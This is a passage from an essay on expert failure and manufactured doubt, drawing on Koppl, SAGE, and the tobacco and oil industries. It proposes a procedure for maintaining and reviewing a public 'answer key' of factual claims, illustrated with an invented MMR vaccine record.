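In *Public health and expert failure*, the economist Roger Koppl (2021) gives a general explanation of why relying on one official source is risky. He defines an expert as anyone paid for an opinion and assumes that experts respond to incentives like everyone else. In his theory, bad advice is most likely when a single expert body decides for other people, and least likely when competing experts advise people who then decide for themselves. The risk also rises when advice has only one buyer, because even competing experts will hesitate to displease their only customer.

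The incentives can also distort honest work. Koppl describes an econometrician who searches hard for a mistake after an unwelcome result but less hard after a welcome one, and so produces biased results without intending to. Somebody who maintains an answer key could easily do the same by checking studies that count against an entry more closely than studies that support it.

Koppl's main example is SAGE, the group that gives the British government scientific advice in emergencies. During the 2009 flu pandemic, SAGE reviewed modelling from three independent groups and took care to tell ministers how uncertain the modelling was. By May 2020 the government described SAGE's role as giving "unified scientific advice". Two officials largely controlled who took part, and the core group had no economists. A parliamentary committee later urged the Treasury to measure the harms and benefits of alternative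 policies, which Koppl takes as a sign that economic costs had received too little weight. He wants the government to seek separate opinions from several teams in several disciplines.

One case can't establish the theory, and some of the blame may belong to the Treasury rather than to SAGE. Koppl grants that most alleged failures of pandemic advice are contested. But his argument for involving several disciplines fits the earlier reversals well, since specialists in hospital infection needed physicists to correct the 5-micron cutoff. The same argument counts against modelled democracy with a single official answer key, because whoever wrote the key would have a monopoly and the resulting estimate would decide policy.

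A related worry is that a government guided by informed preferences might stop looking for its own mistakes. In the conference paper *Flawed Wisdom*, Lucky (2019) objects that Brennan treats knowledge as already available to the right voters, although governments help determine what people find out. For example, a county in Pennsylvania used an algorithm to predict child abuse from government records. Because public benefits went only to poor families, the county had far more records on them, so the algorithm flagged poor families and overlooked richer ones. Nobody had intended the welfare rules to determine what child protection officers would know. Lucky concludes that rule by the informed could improve decisions at first and then worsen them by producing less research, worse research or research on different questions.

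Lucky doesn't show that this would happen, and expects the results to vary between policy areas. But fixing facts would make one version of the problem almost certain. Suppose a policy wastes $100 million if the claim behind it is false, and a trial could settle the claim before the policy starts. If the government were 90% confident in the claim, it would adopt the policy without a trial, so the trial has a 10% chance of saving $100 million and is worth up to $10 million. If the answer key fixes the claim as true, the trial appears worthless, and a model will predict that no informed person wants to pay for it. The government would then fund only research that takes its accepted facts for granted.

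Real governments don't always behave this way. The US government paid for the Women's Health Initiative, whose results helped overturn the government's own advice on total fat. Kennedy's programme shows a different danger. It has spent public money looking for support for a claim that researchers had already tested many times. Helen Tager-Flusberg, who leads a coalition of autism scientists, told Seitz and Armour that it was "the most closed project that I've ever heard of".

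### Manufactured doubt

More competition among experts doesn't always help, because some of them may be paid to create doubt. By the early 1950s, British and American studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. In January 1954, American tobacco companies published a statement in more than 400 newspapers, denying there was proof and promising to fund research. A 1969 memo from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson contains the line "Doubt is our product". In 2006, a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

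Some of the doubts were specific enough to deserve an answer. Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics and a consultant to the tobacco industry, suggested that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. Like Rajan in his warning about bankers' pay, Fisher described a particular way the claim could be wrong.

In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues argued against the hypothesis that a gene explains the link between smoking and lung cancer. If smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, and a gene explains all the difference, then the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 10% of non-smokers carried it, at least 90% of smokers would have to. If 12% of non-smokers carried it, the explanation would be impossible, because more than 100% of smokers would need the gene. Nobody had found anything so closely tied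 to smoking. The hypothesis also didn't easily explain why people who quit had a lower risk than people who kept smoking, since quitting doesn't change anyone's genes.

A modeller could reasonably have reviewed the claim that smoking causes lung cancer when Fisher raised his objection. After 1959, repeating the objection without new evidence was no reason to review the claim again, but the tobacco industry kept describing the question as open for decades.

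Opponents of climate policy used similar methods. One goal of a 1998 plan drawn up at the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, was for average citizens to recognise uncertainties in climate science. The oil company Exxon publicly stressed the uncertainty of warming projections, but Geoffrey Supran and colleagues (2023) found that most of the projections its own scientists made between 1977 and 2003 were accurate.

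Campaigns like these can work without convincing anybody that a claim is false. In the food tax example, 25 of every 100 people would support the tax only at a credence of 0.95 or more. Lowering the credence from 0.96 to 0.9 would therefore cut informed support from 80% to 55%, even though everyone would still think the claim very probably true. An answer key with credences is more honest than one with fixed facts, but an industry can change its results with a smaller shift in belief.

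It is safer to let almost anyone trigger a review but to change an entry only for evidence. Barring people with a financial interest wouldn't solve the problem, because some of them are right and independent experts share mistakes too.

### A working procedure

Each entry needs a record. Here is an invented one for the MMR vaccine.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | MMR vaccination raises a child's risk of autism. |
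| Status | False, as far as studies can tell. In 657,461 Danish children the ratio was 0.93 (0.85–1.02). |
| Date and sources | Checked 5 December 2026 against the Danish study and the latest systematic reviews |
| Triggers for review | A source is retracted; a large new study finds a ratio clearly above 1; an official body changes its position; two years pass without a check |
| Estimates that depend on it | Support for school vaccine requirements; support for further research on vaccines and autism |
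| Log | 20 November 2025: the CDC changed its page. The reviewers found no new study behind the change. Status unchanged. |

The record for each claim should cite the study or review itself, not an agency's summary of it. If several sources copied a figure from one place, the record should list only the original. When a claim has stopped being true, the record also needs the date it stopped.

The modeller should write down what will trigger a review of a fact before knowing which trigger will occur, which makes it harder to search for mistakes only in unwelcome studies. A limit of two years between reviews is reasonable for medical claims, since nearly a quarter of the systematic reviews that Shojania and colleagues followed needed updating within that time. A retraction should lead to a check within days. Under these triggers, the CDC's change would have started a review, as a new trial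 would, but the review would have left the fact as it was.

**Dependent estimates.** When an entry changes, the modeller has to recalculate every estimate that used it and tell whoever relied on the old estimates. Without a list of the estimates that use each entry, some old ones will stay in use. The list should also include other entries that rest on the same study or assumption.

Anyone should be able to object to an entry by pointing to new evidence, an error in a source, or a way to test the claim. Objectors should disclose who pays them, but payment shouldn't disqualify them. Two reviewers from different fields, neither of whom wrote the entry, should publish an answer within, say, 30 days. If they reject the objection, the objector can publish an estimate that uses a different credence, but must raise something new to object again. A health secretary can object like anyone else but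 can't edit the entry.

If one office appoints all the reviewers, it has the monopoly that Koppl warns about. Several institutions could share the appointments instead. It would also help to publish the whole key under terms that let a rival group copy it, change the entries it disputes and rerun the analysis on the same survey data.

A public log should record rejected changes as well as accepted ones, with the date and reason for each. The educational site History of Vaccines did something close to this in its article *Why Have Vaccines Been Ruled Out as a Cause of Autism?*. In a note at the top, dated 24 November 2025, the site explains that it updated the article because of misleading claims on the CDC's page. The note dates the CDC's change to Wednesday 18 November, but that Wednesday was the 19th. Readers can catch this error only because the site published the date and its reason.

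**Decisions that can be undone.** The modeller should keep every old version of the key, so that they can restore an entry and rerun the estimates that used it. Policymakers should prefer a trial period or an expiry date when the majority depends on a doubtful claim. Facebook could withdraw its rule on the origin of COVID-19, but a child who misses a measles vaccine because of a mistaken entry may catch measles before anyone corrects the entry. If a wrong entry could do irreversible harm, the modeller should finish the review before publishing an estimate that uses the new claim.
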